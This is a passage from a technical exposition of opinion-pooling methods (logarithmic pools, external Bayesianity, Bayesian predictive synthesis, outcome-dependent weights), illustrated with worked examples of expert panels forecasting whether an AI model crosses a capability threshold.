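The logarithmic opinion pool has the property. Its density is

f(y) = c × f₁(y)^w₁ × … × fₖ(y)^wₖ,

where the weights are non-negative and sum to one and c rescales the total to one. de Carvalho, Villela and colleagues (2021), in *Combining probability distributions*, give the proof in two lines. If every assessor multiplies their density by ℓ(y), the product gains the factor ℓ(y) raised to the power w₁ + … + wₖ. The weights sum to one, so this is just ℓ(y), which is what updating the pool would have contributed.

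For a yes-or-no event, the logarithmic pool averages the assessors' log odds. With two equally weighted assessors, the pooled odds are the square root of the product of their odds. If their odds are 1/4 and 3/2, the pooled odds before the test result are √(1/4 × 3/2) = 0.612, a probability of 0.380. The test result multiplies the odds by 4, which gives 2.449, a probability of 0.710. Updating each assessor's odds first and then pooling gives the same odds, √(1 × 6) = 2.449.

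| Rule in the event case, starting from equal weights | Update, then pool | Pool, then update |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool, weights left alone | 0.679 | 0.727 |
| Linear pool, weights updated too | 0.727 | 0.727 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.710 | 0.710 |

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) interprets this as averaging evidence. If the assessors started from a common prior, each one's log odds are the prior log odds plus the strength of the evidence they have seen. The pool is then the forecast of an imaginary assessor who saw evidence of average strength. However, if the assessors saw separate evidence, it should be added instead of averaged. When two assessors each move from even odds to 0.8 on separate evidence, the correct forecast is 0.94, but the logarithmic and linear pools both give 0.8.

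In the score case, the equal-weight logarithmic pool is N(1, 1), the same forecast that averaging the quantiles gives. It is still too wide, and it puts the probability of a crossing at only 0.16. When assessors disagree widely, the logarithmic pool can also peak at scores that both thought very unlikely. For example, it combines N(0, 1) and N(6, 1) into N(3, 1), whereas the linear pool would keep two separate peaks.

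There is a good argument for the logarithmic pool under the logarithmic score. Neyman and Roughgarden (2022), in *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses*, describe it as the forecast with the largest guaranteed improvement over trusting a randomly chosen assessor. In the event case, it improves on the assessors' average score by 0.092 whether or not the model crosses. The linear pool's improvement is 0.144 if the model crosses but only 0.059 if it does not. *LLM-Prior* (2025), which describes how to draw prior distributions from language models and combine them, favours the logarithmic pool mostly because it is externally Bayesian.

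### Why the average has to be geometric

Genest (1984), in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups*, proved that the logarithmic pool is the only externally Bayesian rule under certain conditions, which Faria and Smith spell out. The outcome must be continuous, and every density must be positive everywhere. Apart from rescaling, the pooled density at a point must depend only on the assessors' densities at that point, through a function P that is the same at every point. The result counts "dictatorship", in which a single assessor has all the weight, as a special case of the logarithmic pool.

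The reasoning resembles the proof of McConway's theorem about the linear pool. Take two possible scores, a and b, and let x and z be the lists of the assessors' densities at each. The pooled densities at a and b have the ratio P(x)/P(z). Now suppose that evidence arrives which does not help to distinguish a from b but changes how likely other scores are. Bayes' rule divides each assessor's densities at a and b by that assessor's constant mᵢ, and these constants can differ from one assessor to the next. The pooled ratio of a to b must not move, so

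P(x₁/m₁, …, xₖ/mₖ) / P(z₁/m₁, …, zₖ/mₖ) = P(x) / P(z).

Rescaling one assessor's densities therefore multiplies P by a factor that does not depend on what the densities were. This means P must turn products into products, much as McConway's rule had to turn sums into sums. The only well-behaved functions that do this have the form x₁^w₁ × … × xₖ^wₖ, times a constant. If evidence favours a over b by a factor of 4, updating before pooling multiplies every assessor's ratio by 4, and so multiplies the pooled ratio by 4 to the power w₁ + … + wₖ. Updating after pooling multiplies the pooled ratio by 4, so the two orders agree only if the weights sum to one.

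Genest, McConway and Schervish (1986), in *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators*, allowed the function P to vary from point to point. The general form is then

f(y) = c × g(y) × f₁(y)^w₁ × … × fₖ(y)^wₖ,

where g is any bounded positive function and the weights still sum to one but may be negative. *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (2022) points out that g can represent the decision maker's own opinion. It also notes that negative weights drop out when the forecasts are ordinary densities on a continuous scale, and that g disappears if the rule must adopt any forecast that all the assessors share. Without the condition that pooling works point by point, many more rules are externally Bayesian, and they have no simple form. That condition carries much of the weight, and Faria and Smith call it strong and rather arbitrary.

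The 1986 theorem also requires a range of outcomes that can be split into at least four parts with positive probability, and a yes-or-no crossing has only two. The argument above fails for a crossing because there are no "other scores" for the evidence to change. Pooling and updating can then be done in either order under any rule for which adding the same amount to everyone's log odds adds that amount to the pooled log odds. Taking the highest probability on the panel is one such rule, and taking the median is another. In the event case, the highest probability is 0.6 before the new result and 0.857 after it, whether pooling or updating comes first. Genest's theorem, like McConway's, therefore gives some reason to prefer one rule only when the panel is forecasting a score rather than a bare crossing.

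### Evidence that only shifts the odds

Real evaluation results are often ambiguous. Suppose a model solves a hard exploit task, but the logs leave some doubt about whether it did so unaided or had seen the solution in training. After reading the logs, nobody is certain, though everyone thinks "unaided" more likely than before. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases. A person sets new probabilities for the uncertain possibilities E₁, E₂ and so on, and keeps the old probabilities of everything else conditional on each:

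q(A) = Σ q(Eₖ) p(A | Eₖ).

Wagner (2010), in *Jeffrey conditioning and external Bayesianity*, proved that a pooling rule for discrete distributions is externally Bayesian if and only if it also commutes with Jeffrey conditioning. In this theorem, assessors learn the same thing when they all multiply their odds between the possibilities by the same factors. Stewart and Ojea Quintana note that if the assessors instead all end up with the same new probabilities, both the linear and the logarithmic pool fail to commute in general.

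With the logarithmic pool, the order can change the result. Suppose both assessors update their probability of "unaided" to 0.8. They give a crossing probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6 if the model was unaided, and both give it 0.1 if it was not. Pooling first and then setting "unaided" to 0.8 leaves it at 0.8, but updating first and then pooling all four combinations gives it 0.785. A panel that wants to use Wagner's result should therefore ask its members how strongly the logs support one explanation over the other, rather than what probabilities they reached after updating.

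### The clash with marginalization

The 0.785 comes from a more general fault: the geometric pool can give different answers depending on whether outcomes are merged before or after pooling. Suppose two assessors forecast whether a model will show no dangerous capability, partial capability or full capability. One reports 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the other reports 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. The geometric averages are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2, which sum to 0.9. After rescaling, the pool gives "no capability" 0.556 and "any capability" 0.444, although both assessors put the chance of some capability at 0.5. If the decision maker merges partial and full capability before pooling, the answer is 0.5.

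Disagreement about how capable the model will be has lowered the probability that it will be capable at all. Sharper disagreement lowers it further. If one assessor reports 0.5, 0.49 and 0.01 and the other reports 0.5, 0.01 and 0.49, the pooled probability of any capability is only 0.22, although both assessors put it at 0.5. This is alarming in a safety setting, since the forecast can fall simply because the question's writer divided the dangerous outcomes more finely.

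*A Bayesian Aggregation Paradox*, a forum post on a similar example, attributes the problem to the merging of outcomes. Suppose that in the first example a new test result is four times as likely under full capability as under either of the other outcomes. For the first assessor, whose 0.5 for "any capability" is mostly partial, the result is 1.6 times as likely under "any capability" as under none. For the second, it is 3.4 times as likely. The assessors agree on how likely the result is under each of the three outcomes, but they no longer share a likelihood once partial and full capability are merged, and external Bayesianity applies only to shared likelihoods. A commenter on the post instead attributes the problem to the assessors' different beliefs about what will happen if the outcome in question does not occur. Either way, the example qualifies the calculation that opened this section.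 A capability threshold merges many possible scores into "crossing", so two assessors who expect different scores above it may have good reason to multiply their odds by different amounts after seeing the same evidence.

*Fusion of Probability Density Functions* shows that, for densities, the only rule that is both externally Bayesian and satisfies marginalization is a dictatorship, which gives one assessor all the weight. This is mostly because marginalization allows only linear pools, possibly with a fixed distribution added, and Bayes' rule changes the weights of a linear pool unless one assessor has all the weight. Dictatorship also has ten of the twelve desirable properties of pooling rules that the paper lists, which is a good reason not to choose a rule by counting its properties.

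Stewart and Ojea Quintana avoid the conflict by keeping the whole set of weighted averages, rather than a single number, and updating every member of it. In the event case, the set runs from 0.2 to 0.6 before the test result and from 0.5 to 0.857 after it, whether pooling or updating comes first. Merging outcomes also causes no problem. The set accurately describes a divided panel, but a developer with a trigger at 0.7 still does not know whether to act.

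### One assessor's veto

If any assessor with positive weight gives an outcome zero probability, the logarithmic pool does too. Reports very close to zero have nearly the same effect. Neyman and Roughgarden give the example of forecasts of 0.001 and 0.5, which the logarithmic pool combines to about 0.03 and the linear pool to 0.25. If the model then crosses the threshold, the penalty is 3.5 for the logarithmic pool and 1.4 for the linear pool. If the lower forecast is one in a million instead, the logarithmic pool gives 0.001 and its penalty is 6.9. The logarithmic pool's penalty can exceed the better assessor's by any amount, whereas the linear pool's can exceed it only by a limited amount. A larger panel reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. If nine assessors say 0.5 and a tenth says one in a million, the logarithmic pool gives 0.20.

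Neyman and Roughgarden defend the logarithmic pool's behaviour when assessors are calibrated. A calibrated assessor who says 0.001 must have strong evidence, while a colleague who says 0.5 may have none, so a pooled forecast near 0.03 is sensible. Under the same assumption, they construct a method for learning the weights whose average penalty approaches that of the best fixed weights. Without calibration, no method can guarantee this, because one confident miss can add a larger penalty than later forecasts can offset.

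Vetoes can even be helpful. Baccelli and Stewart (2020), in *Support for Geometric Pooling*, consider assessors who share a prior and then each learn a true fact that rules out certain outcomes. Under the paper's assumptions, the logarithmic pool gives exactly the answer that a Bayesian would reach from all the reports. In the earlier example, when the result will be middle, the two assessors between them rule out low and high. The logarithmic pool then gives middle a probability of 1, while the linear pool could give it only ½.

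That argument requires every zero to be right. An assessor who rules out a crossing because the model failed with poor scaffolding has learned only a lower bound on its capability. The pooled probability would still be zero, and no later evidence could raise it. If one assessor rules out a crossing and another is certain of it, the product is zero for every outcome, so the pool is undefined. The obvious precaution is to forbid reports below some floor, but the choice of floor then matters a good deal.

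### Who needs the property

Assessors may also have private evidence. If only Assessor 1 sees the new test result in the event case, the logarithmic pool's odds rise by a factor of 2 instead of 4, and its probability goes to 0.551 instead of 0.710. The pool gives the result only half its weight because the other assessor did not see it. In *A theory of Bayesian groups* (2019), Dietrich proves that no well-behaved rule can handle both shared and private evidence correctly when the evidence, like most test results, is not itself among the outcomes that the panel forecasts. Shared evidence requires a weighted geometric rule whose weights sum to one, while private evidence requires every weight to equal one.

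The logarithmic pool also keeps its weights fixed however well or badly the assessors predicted the evidence. Faria and Smith report that Lindley thought it perverse for a group to have to settle the weights in advance. They propose loosening the property so that, if the members agree on which quantities influence which others, the weights for a later quantity can depend on the values of earlier ones. For example, the weights on forecasts of a model's ability to exploit flaws might depend on how well it turned out to find them. De Carvalho and colleagues instead put a probability distribution over the weights and update it from data, though they warn that the data may not determine the weights.

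Lindley also had a more basic objection, which *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) summarises and attributes to Genest and Zidek as well. A pooled distribution is not any one person's belief, so there is no reason to expect it to behave like one. A single Bayesian decision maker has their own beliefs and treats the assessors' reports as evidence. That person is already consistent and gains nothing by requiring a pooling formula to be externally Bayesian.

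The event case shows why. With a shared prior of 0.1 and separate evidence, dividing the product of the assessors' odds by the prior odds of 1/9 gave the right answer before the test result, which was odds of 3.375, or a probability of 0.77. The test result multiplies those odds by 4 to give 13.5, or 0.93. If the decision maker hears only the updated reports, with odds of 1 and 6, the same formula gives 1 × 6 × 9 = 54, or 0.98, because it counts the test result twice. So the formula is not externally Bayesian. But the decision maker knows that both assessors have seen the result, and therefore divides by the updated prior odds of 4/9 instead, which gives 13.5 again. All three figures in the table above are well short of 0.93, including the one from the rule that passes Madansky's test.

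Dietrich replies that a Bayesian who stands outside the group and learns from its members ends up with a planner's opinion, whereas a group's opinion should depend only on what its members think. Genest and Zidek (1986), in *Combining Probability Distributions*, likewise treat forming a consensus and using experts as separate problems. A safety panel whose members must issue one forecast together, with no chair whose prior the others accept, can benefit from a rule that nobody can exploit by choosing when to vote. The panel may reasonably accept the logarithmic pool's faults to get such a rule, provided that it fixes the list of outcomes beforehand and guards against members carelessly giving an outcome zero probability.

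The reply is much weaker when one person or office receives the forecasts and has to answer for the decision. That decision maker can have a prior and can ask what evidence each assessor saw. It is harder to estimate how probable these particular reports would be under each possible outcome, because the decision maker must judge every assessor's skill and how much their evidence overlaps.

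## Bayesian predictive synthesis: treating the forecasts as data

A decision maker with a prior can, in principle, treat the assessors' reports like any other evidence and apply Bayes' theorem. If H stands for all the reports, the forecast is

p(y | H) = p(y) × p(H | y) / p(H),

where p(y) is the decision maker's prior for the outcome and p(H | y) is the probability of getting these reports if the outcome is y. In the event case, suppose the prior is 0.1 and the decision maker thinks that reports of 0.2 and 0.6 are 30 times as likely when the model will cross the threshold as when it will not. The prior odds of 1/9 become 30/9, a probability of 0.77.

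The hard part is working out the figure of 30. The decision maker needs the probability of every possible combination of reports under each outcome. Even if assessors round to the nearest tenth, two of them can give 121 pairs of reports, and five can give 161,051 combinations. When the assessors forecast a score, each report is a whole curve, so the decision maker needs a probability distribution over sets of curves that accounts for how the assessors' errors are related. McAlinn and West (2016), in *Dynamic Bayesian Predictive Synthesis in Time Series Forecasting*, write that such a model "is not easily conceptualized".

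In Bayesian predictive synthesis, the decision maker states only a few features of this enormous prior and then uses a formula coherent with them, meaning that at least one complete set of beliefs has those features and leads to that formula.

### Knowing only what reports to expect

The idea goes back to Genest and Schervish's *Modeling Expert Judgments for Bayesian Updating* (1985). Their decision maker has a prior p for an event and an expected value μᵢ for each assessor's report qᵢ, but does not specify how the reports will vary around those values. For consistency, they require the updated probability, averaged over the possible reports, to equal the prior. Otherwise the decision maker would expect the reports to raise or lower the probability on average, and should already have adjusted the prior.

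Because only the expected reports are settled, the condition has to hold for every distribution of reports with those means. Masuda and Irie (2024), in *On the Proofs of the Predictive Synthesis Formula*, restate the result. The updated probability must have the form

p* = p + λ₁(q₁ − μ₁) + … + λₖ(qₖ − μₖ),

where each λᵢ is a constant that sets how far a surprise from assessor i moves the decision maker.

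The case of one assessor shows why the formula has to be a straight line. Suppose the assessor will report either a, which is below μ, or b, which is above it, with probabilities that make the mean μ. The average of p*(a) and p*(b), weighted by those probabilities, then has to equal p. On a graph, this puts the point (μ, p) on the straight line between (a, p*(a)) and (b, p*(b)). This must hold for every choice of a and b, so the graph of p* is a straight line.

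If the decision maker expects each assessor to report p, the formula becomes a linear opinion pool with the decision maker's own prior as one of the opinions. In the event case, a prior of 0.1, expected reports of 0.1 and coefficients of 0.3 give 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.28, and the prior has a weight of 0.4. With coefficients of 0.5, the prior has no weight and the result is the ordinary average, 0.4. Positive coefficients cannot total more than one here, because two reports of zero would then produce a negative probability.

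The formula can also correct for an assessor's bias. If the prior is 0.1 but the decision maker expects an alarmist assessor to say 0.3, a report of 0.3 leaves the probability at 0.1. The coefficient can be at most 1/3, again to keep the probability from going below zero, so a report of 0.6 raises the probability to at most 0.2.

Romeijn (2020), in *An Interpretation of Weights in Linear Opinion Pooling*, works out what beliefs would justify a given weighted average. Suppose someone has a prior of 0.1 and gives equal weight to that prior and a single assessor's forecast. By Romeijn's formulas, they must treat the assessor's certainty of a crossing as evidence of 11 to 1 in favour, and certainty of no crossing as evidence of about 2 to 1 against. They must also expect the assessor's forecast to be 0.1 on average. A decision maker has a reason to average if they would accept these figures,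 and should otherwise use another formula.

### When the reports are independent given the outcome

Genest and Schervish also derived a product formula for assessors whose reports are independent given that the event will happen, and independent given that it will not. The formula follows from Bayes' theorem. On its own, report i would take the decision maker from p to pᵢ = p + λᵢ(qᵢ − μᵢ). Conditional independence means that the likelihood ratios of the reports multiply, so the updated odds are

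p* / (1 − p*) = [p / (1 − p)]^(1−k) × [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] × … × [pₖ / (1 − pₖ)].

If the decision maker would adopt each assessor's report if it were the only one, then pᵢ = qᵢ. For two assessors, the rule is then to multiply their odds and divide by the prior odds, which gave 0.77 in the event case. Tammet, Järv and Draheim point out in *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) that leaving out the division counts the prior twice unless the prior is one half. With a prior of 0.1, this mistake lowers the result from 0.77 to 0.27. If the decision maker trusts the assessors less and uses coefficients of 0.5, the two reports would give 0.15 and 0.35 separately and 0.46 together. The linear formula with the same coefficients gives 0.40.

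The two formulas differ because the linear one has to work however the reports are related. Suppose each assessor reports 0.6 with probability 1/6 and 0 otherwise, so that each expected report is 0.1. With full trust, the product formula gives 0.95 if both report 0.6 and zero if either reports 0. Its average is 0.16 if the two always agree and 0.03 if their reports are unrelated. It averages 0.1, matching the prior, only if both report 0.6 about 10.5% of the time, as conditional independence implies. The linear formula with coefficients of 0.5 gives 0.6, 0.3 or 0, and averages 0.1 however often the reports coincide. It is therefore consistent with the prior even when the decision maker doesn't know how the reports are related, but it doesn't provide the extra confidence that separate evidence would justify.

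### From one event to a full distribution

West and Crosse (1992), in *Modelling Probabilistic Agent Opinion*, rewrote the linear formula for one assessor as

p* = P(E | q = 1) × q + P(E | q = 0) × (1 − q).

The decision maker now estimates the event's probability twice, once supposing the assessor is certain it will happen and once supposing the assessor is certain it will not. The decision maker then uses the assessor's report to weight the two estimates.

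They extended this to an assessor who divides probability among several outcomes, which need not be the outcomes the decision maker cares about. Suppose an assessor forecasts a model's score on an automated test, while the decision maker wants to know whether an internal panel will judge that the model has reached a capability threshold. The decision maker would give that judgement a probability of 0.05 if the assessor were certain the score would be below 40%, 0.2 if certain it would be at least 40% but below 70%, and 0.8 if certain it would be 70% or more. The assessor actually gives the three bands probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so the decision maker's forecast is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.245.

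If the bands become narrower and narrower, the sum turns into an integral. For k assessors with densities f₁, …, fₖ, the full formula is

p(y | H) = ∫ α(y | x₁, …, xₖ) f₁(x₁) × … × fₖ(xₖ) dx₁ … dxₖ.

Here α is the synthesis function (unrelated to the α of the beta transformation), the distribution that the decision maker would adopt for the outcome if Assessor 1 named exactly x₁, Assessor 2 named exactly x₂, and so on. The assessors don't actually name these values, so statisticians call them latent. Under the formula, the decision maker can simulate their forecast by repeatedly drawing a value from each assessor's distribution and then an outcome from the synthesis function given those values.

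Users of the method usually cite West and Crosse and a companion paper, West's *Modelling Agent Forecast Distributions* (1992), as the source of this formula. Masuda and Irie found that neither paper contains a proof for several assessors who each give a full distribution. Genest and Schervish had covered the case of several assessors and one event, and West and Crosse had covered one assessor and many events. Masuda and Irie gave two proofs of the remaining case in 2024, well after economists had begun using the formula.

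Their proof assumes that the decision maker specifies only the expected reports, which forces the assessors' effects to add up. Suppose a crossing has a probability of 0.05 if both assessors are certain that it will not happen, and 0.3 if exactly one is certain that it will. Switching one assessor from certain it won't happen to certain it will adds 0.25, so the probability must be 0.55 if both are certain that it will. McAlinn and West instead have the decision maker specify the expected product of the assessors' densities, m(x) = E[f₁(x₁) × … × fₖ(xₖ)], which includes information about how the reports tend to vary together. The synthesis function can then give, say, 0.9 when both assessors are certain that the crossing will happen.

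Even so, McAlinn and West state only that some complete Bayesian models lead to the synthesis formula. Others do not, including the one behind Genest and Schervish's product formula. Any synthesis with a fixed α must be a straight line in one report when the other is held fixed, and the product formula generally is not. Someone who is sure that the assessors' evidence is conditionally independent therefore has a reason to use the product formula instead.

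### Fitting the prior, and the racehorse

The synthesis function has to agree with what the decision maker believed before any reports arrived:

p(y) = ∫ α(y | x) m(x) dx.

Here the consistency condition applies to a whole distribution. If the assessors report exactly what the decision maker expected, so that the product of their densities equals m(x), the forecast stays at the prior, as Johnson and West (2018) note in *Bayesian Predictive Synthesis*, an early version of their work on the method.

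The update replaces m(x) with the product of the reported densities and leaves α unchanged. *Bayesian Predictive Synthesis with Outcome-Dependent Pools* (Johnson and West, 2018) explains that this is Jeffrey's rule for evidence that changes only the distribution of x. The paper uses Jeffrey's example of a bet on a racehorse that runs better in mud. Suppose the horse wins with probability 0.5 in rain and 0.1 on a dry track, and the bettor gives rain a probability of 0.3. The horse's chance of winning is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.22. If a professional forecaster then puts rain at 0.8, the bettor replaces 0.3 with 0.8 and gets 0.42. The probabilities of winning in rain and on a dry track stay the same, because a weather forecast gives no information about how well the horse runs in either condition.

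In a synthesis, the latent values correspond to the weather and α to the horse's record. Keeping α fixed assumes that the reports change the decision maker's view of the latent values but not of how those values relate to the outcome. This assumption is less obviously right for capability forecasts than for rain. Suppose a decision maker with a prior of 0.1 would move to 0 if a single assessor were certain of no crossing, and to 1 if the assessor were certain of a crossing. The formula then gives 0.5 for a report of 0.5. But an assessor who reports 0.5 may have no idea, in which case the decision maker would rather stay at 0.1. The formula does not allow this without also changing the decision maker's probabilities for when the assessor is certain.

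The synthesis function α stays fixed only during a single update. Once outcomes are known, the decision maker can use them to choose a different α for the next evaluation.

### Why multiplying the densities does not assume independence

Johnson and West, like Masuda and Irie, stress that multiplying the assessors' densities in the formula does not assume that the assessors are independent. The latent values are independent only once the decision maker has the reports, and the reports themselves can be related in almost any way. The decision maker's beliefs about that relationship have to enter through α and m(x).

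Take the numbers from before, with probabilities of a crossing of 0.05, 0.3 and 0.9 when neither, exactly one or both of the assessors are certain that it will happen. Reports of 0.2 and 0.6 then give

0.32 × 0.05 + 0.56 × 0.3 + 0.12 × 0.9 = 0.292,

where 0.32, 0.56 and 0.12 are the chances of drawing no, one or two latent crossings. Suppose the decision maker had expected both reports to average 0.2 and to be unrelated, which makes the expected product of the two reports 0.04. The same calculation with expected values in place of the reports gives a prior of 0.164.

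Another decision maker has the same prior and the same expected reports, but thinks the assessors read the same sources and that their reports tend to move together. The expected product of the reports is now 0.1. If the first two probabilities stay at 0.05 and 0.3, the third must fall from 0.9 to 0.69 to keep the prior at 0.164, because two certain assessors are less convincing to someone who expects them to agree anyway. Reports of 0.2 and 0.6 then give 0.267 instead of 0.292, even though both calculations multiply the assessors' probabilities in the same way.

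This also means the formula does not detect overlapping evidence for the decision maker. If α treats two copies of one opinion as separate opinions, the forecast will count that opinion twice.

### Synthesis as a regression

With ten assessors and a yes-or-no event, a completely free synthesis function needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 separate probabilities. A practical method has to choose a simpler form. For scores, McAlinn and West use a linear regression on the latent values, in which α is the normal distribution

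N(θ₀ + θ₁x₁ + … + θₖxₖ, v).

If assessor i reports a distribution with mean aᵢ and variance Vᵢ, the decision maker's forecast has

mean = θ₀ + Σθᵢaᵢ and variance = v + Σθᵢ²Vᵢ.

These two results hold whatever the shape of the reports, and the forecast is itself normal if the reports are.

The coefficients come from the decision maker's expectations. Let M be the covariance matrix of the latent values under m(x), and let r be the vector of their covariances with the outcome. The coefficients are then θ = M⁻¹r. The intercept θ₀ is the prior mean of the outcome minus the sum of the expected latent values, each multiplied by its coefficient θᵢ. The residual variance v is the prior variance of the outcome minus Σrᵢθᵢ.

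Suppose the decision maker's prior for a percentage score has mean 50 and standard deviation 10. Assessor 1 usually runs five points too high, so the expected latent values are 55 and 50. Each latent value has a variance of 100 and a covariance of 60 with the score. The assessors then report N(70, 36) and N(60, 36), and the threshold is 70. The forecast depends on how closely the decision maker expects the two latent values to vary together:

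| Covariance of latent values | Each coefficient | Intercept | Residual variance | Forecast mean | Forecast standard deviation | Probability of at least 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | −13 | 28 | 65 | 7.3 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 0.5 | −2.5 | 40 | 62.5 | 7.6 | 0.16 |
| 60 | 0.375 | 10.6 | 55 | 59.4 | 8.1 | 0.09 |

In the middle row, the intercept corrects for Assessor 1's five-point upward bias, which would otherwise add 2.5 points to the forecast at a coefficient of 0.5. Overlap between the assessors lowers the coefficients, so two similar high reports raise the forecast less. The residual variance measures the error that would remain even if both assessors named exact scores. In the middle row, that error has a standard deviation of 6.3.

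The coefficients do not have to sum to one. In the top row they sum to 1.2 because two assessors with less overlap provide more information together. The negative intercept keeps the forecast centred on the prior when the reports are as expected.

If the assessors had disagreed more, with means of 90 and 40 instead of 70 and 60, every forecast in the table would be the same, because the coefficients are equal and the means still add up to 130. The linear pool, however, would be much wider, with two separate peaks. A decision maker who takes a 50-point gap as a sign that something has gone wrong needs a different synthesis function.

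Nobody is likely to know the covariances in advance, so McAlinn and West estimate the intercept, coefficients and residual variance from past forecasts and results. They let all of these drift over time, since an assessor's bias may change. They apply the method to forecasts of American inflation.

Cabel, Sugasawa and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Spatial Predictive Synthesis*, let the coefficients vary by place instead, because one model of house prices may do well in cities and another in suburbs. They prove that a regression of this kind is the best approximation to the outcome if the outcome and the forecasts all follow Gaussian processes, a standard family of models for quantities that vary smoothly over space. By default, their prior centres each coefficient on 1/k, so the method starts from a simple average of the assessors' values and departs from it only as past results change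 the coefficients.

### The linear pool as a special case

Now suppose the decision maker would respond to exact values from the assessors by believing that one of them is exactly right, with probability wᵢ that it is assessor i. The synthesis function puts a probability of wᵢ on the single point xᵢ:

α(y | x) = w₁δ(y − x₁) + … + wₖδ(y − xₖ),

where δ(y − xᵢ) stands for a distribution concentrated entirely at xᵢ. In the i-th term, integrating over xᵢ replaces it with y and leaves fᵢ(y), while every other assessor's density integrates to one. The result is

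p(y | H) = w₁f₁(y) + … + wₖfₖ(y),

which is the linear opinion pool. The consistency condition requires the decision maker's prior to be the same weighted average of the densities that the assessors were expected to report.

The derivation shows what the pool assumes. If one assessor forecasts a score of exactly 70 and the other exactly 60, a decision maker who uses equal weights must believe that the score will be either 70 or 60, with a probability of one half each, and cannot be 65. That is sensible only if one assessor has the right account and the other is irrelevant. In Tammet and colleagues' description of the same condition, averaging is correct when an unobserved variable selects which of several cases applies and each report is the right probability for its own case. Two evaluators who disagree about which scaffolding the final test will use may fit this description if one of them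 is right, but two who have each seen half the evidence do not.

Bayesian model averaging is a version of the same special case. Its weights are the probabilities that each assessor's model is the true one, and the decision maker updates them by Bayes' rule. In the event case, if the weights start equal and the AI model crosses, they become 0.25 and 0.75. If the assessors give the same two forecasts for the next model, the pooled probability is 0.5 instead of 0.4. After five crossings in a row with the same forecasts, the odds in favour of Assessor 2 are 3⁵ = 243 to 1. The pooled probability is then very nearly 0.6, although five crossings out of five suggest that even 0.6 may be too low. The method can only reweight the assessors' forecasts. Johnson and West address this by giving some weight to a baseline distribution, the decision maker's own fallback forecast, and they also let the other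 weights depend on the outcome.

### What coherence is worth

Johnson and West present these derivations as a foundation for methods that previously had mostly empirical support. The derivations show that a person could use a linear pool without contradicting themselves, but not that the person's beliefs about the assessors are true. The formula allows a very wide range of beliefs, since anyone can choose an α and an m(x) and then calculate the prior that makes them consistent. Johnson and West acknowledge in the early version that there is no "correct" form for the weights in their synthesis function, and that the choice is up to the decision maker.

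The consistency condition rules out few mistakes. In the score case, a decision maker satisfies it even by putting all the weight on the assessor who gets the sign of s₁ wrong, because that assessor's reports, averaged over many evaluations, match the correct prior, N(0, 2). The decision maker could discover the mistake only by comparing past forecasts with past results.

Claims about accuracy need assumptions that the synthesis formula doesn't supply. Cabel and colleagues prove that their forecasts have the lowest possible worst-case error, by a measure related to the logarithmic score, but their proof depends on assumptions about how the data arise and on a suitable choice of priors for the coefficients.

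Coherence can be a reason not to use the linear pool if the decision maker assumes more about the assessors. Romeijn cites a result by Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera for a decision maker who shares a prior with the assessors and defers to them because only they have gathered evidence. If this decision maker pools linearly, the weight on their own prior must be zero or negative. A negative weight makes some sense, because separate evidence can justify a forecast further from the shared prior than any single report. But in Genest and Schervish's formula, the weight on the prior cannot be negative if the decision maker expects each report to equal that prior and all the assessors might report zero, so the weight would have to be zero.

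Romeijn suggests treating linear pooling as a shortcut and checking whether its assumptions hold in each case. For a capability forecast, the decision maker could start by asking what probability they would assign if one assessor were certain that the model will cross the threshold and the other were certain that it will not. Equal weights imply 0.5, which is probably far too low if the first assessor has seen a working exploit and the second has seen only failed attempts.

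## Letting an assessor's weight depend on the outcome

Constant weights cannot suit a panel in which one assessor is better at forecasting low results and another is better at forecasting high ones. Kapetanios, Mitchell and colleagues (2015), in *Generalised density forecast combinations*, let the weights in the linear pool vary with the quantity being forecast:

p(y) = w₁(y)f₁(y) + … + wₖ(y)fₖ(y).

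The decision maker can use the formula without knowing y in advance. Each assessor gives a density to every possible score, and the weights, fixed beforehand, determine how much that density counts at that score. If Assessor 2 has a weight of 0.8 for scores above 70%, the decision maker multiplies Assessor 2's density at those scores by 0.8, whatever the result turns out to be.

Kapetanios and colleagues divide the range of outcomes into regions and choose the weights in each region that give the best average score on past forecasts. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) reports that they proved these estimates converge on the best values as data accumulate, and that they found gains over constant weights in both simulated and real data. Wang and colleagues, however, cite case studies by Baran and Lerch, who found no substantial difference between the linear pool and more elaborate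 nonlinear methods. Each extra region also adds weights to estimate, and past results can't be used to estimate them if none fell in that region, which may be the case above a capability threshold.

### Weights that depend on known features

Weights can also depend on something the decision maker knows before the evaluation, such as whether it tests hacking or biology. Each assessor's weight can then change from one evaluation to the next, but it is the same for every possible score on a given evaluation.

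In *Local prediction pools*, Oelrich, Villani and Ankargren (2021) base each assessor's weight on how well that assessor performed under similar conditions. Suppose Assessor 2's average logarithmic score on five earlier hacking evaluations was 0.2 better than Assessor 1's. In the basic version of their method, the decision maker multiplies 0.2 by five and takes the exponential, which gives odds of 2.7 to 1 in favour of Assessor 2, or weights of 0.27 for Assessor 1 and 0.73 for Assessor 2. If there have been no similar evaluations, the weights are equal.

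These weights always sum to one, so the result is an ordinary linear pool for each question. Estimating them still requires data. Yao, Pirš and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian hierarchical stacking*, shrink the weights for each type of question towards a common average, because separate estimates for small groups are noisy. They warn that if the weights are flexible enough, the best fit to past data picks whichever model happened to suit each past result, which is overfitting.

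Weights that depend on the outcome and weights that depend on characteristics of the series being forecast may both be useful. *Bayesian forecast combination using time-varying features* (2021) criticizes methods such as region-based weights for neglecting those characteristics. But a decision maker may trust one assessor about routine hacking tasks and another about hardened targets. If both kinds of task contribute to the same score, knowing that the evaluation is about hacking does not help the decision maker weight the two assessors.

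### Probabilities that do not sum to one

Dietrich and List's warning that outcome-dependent weights may not produce a probability distribution applies even in the event case. Suppose the decision maker trusts Assessor 2 more about crossings and Assessor 1 more about their absence, and uses these weights:

| Outcome | Weight on Assessor 1 | Weight on Assessor 2 | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
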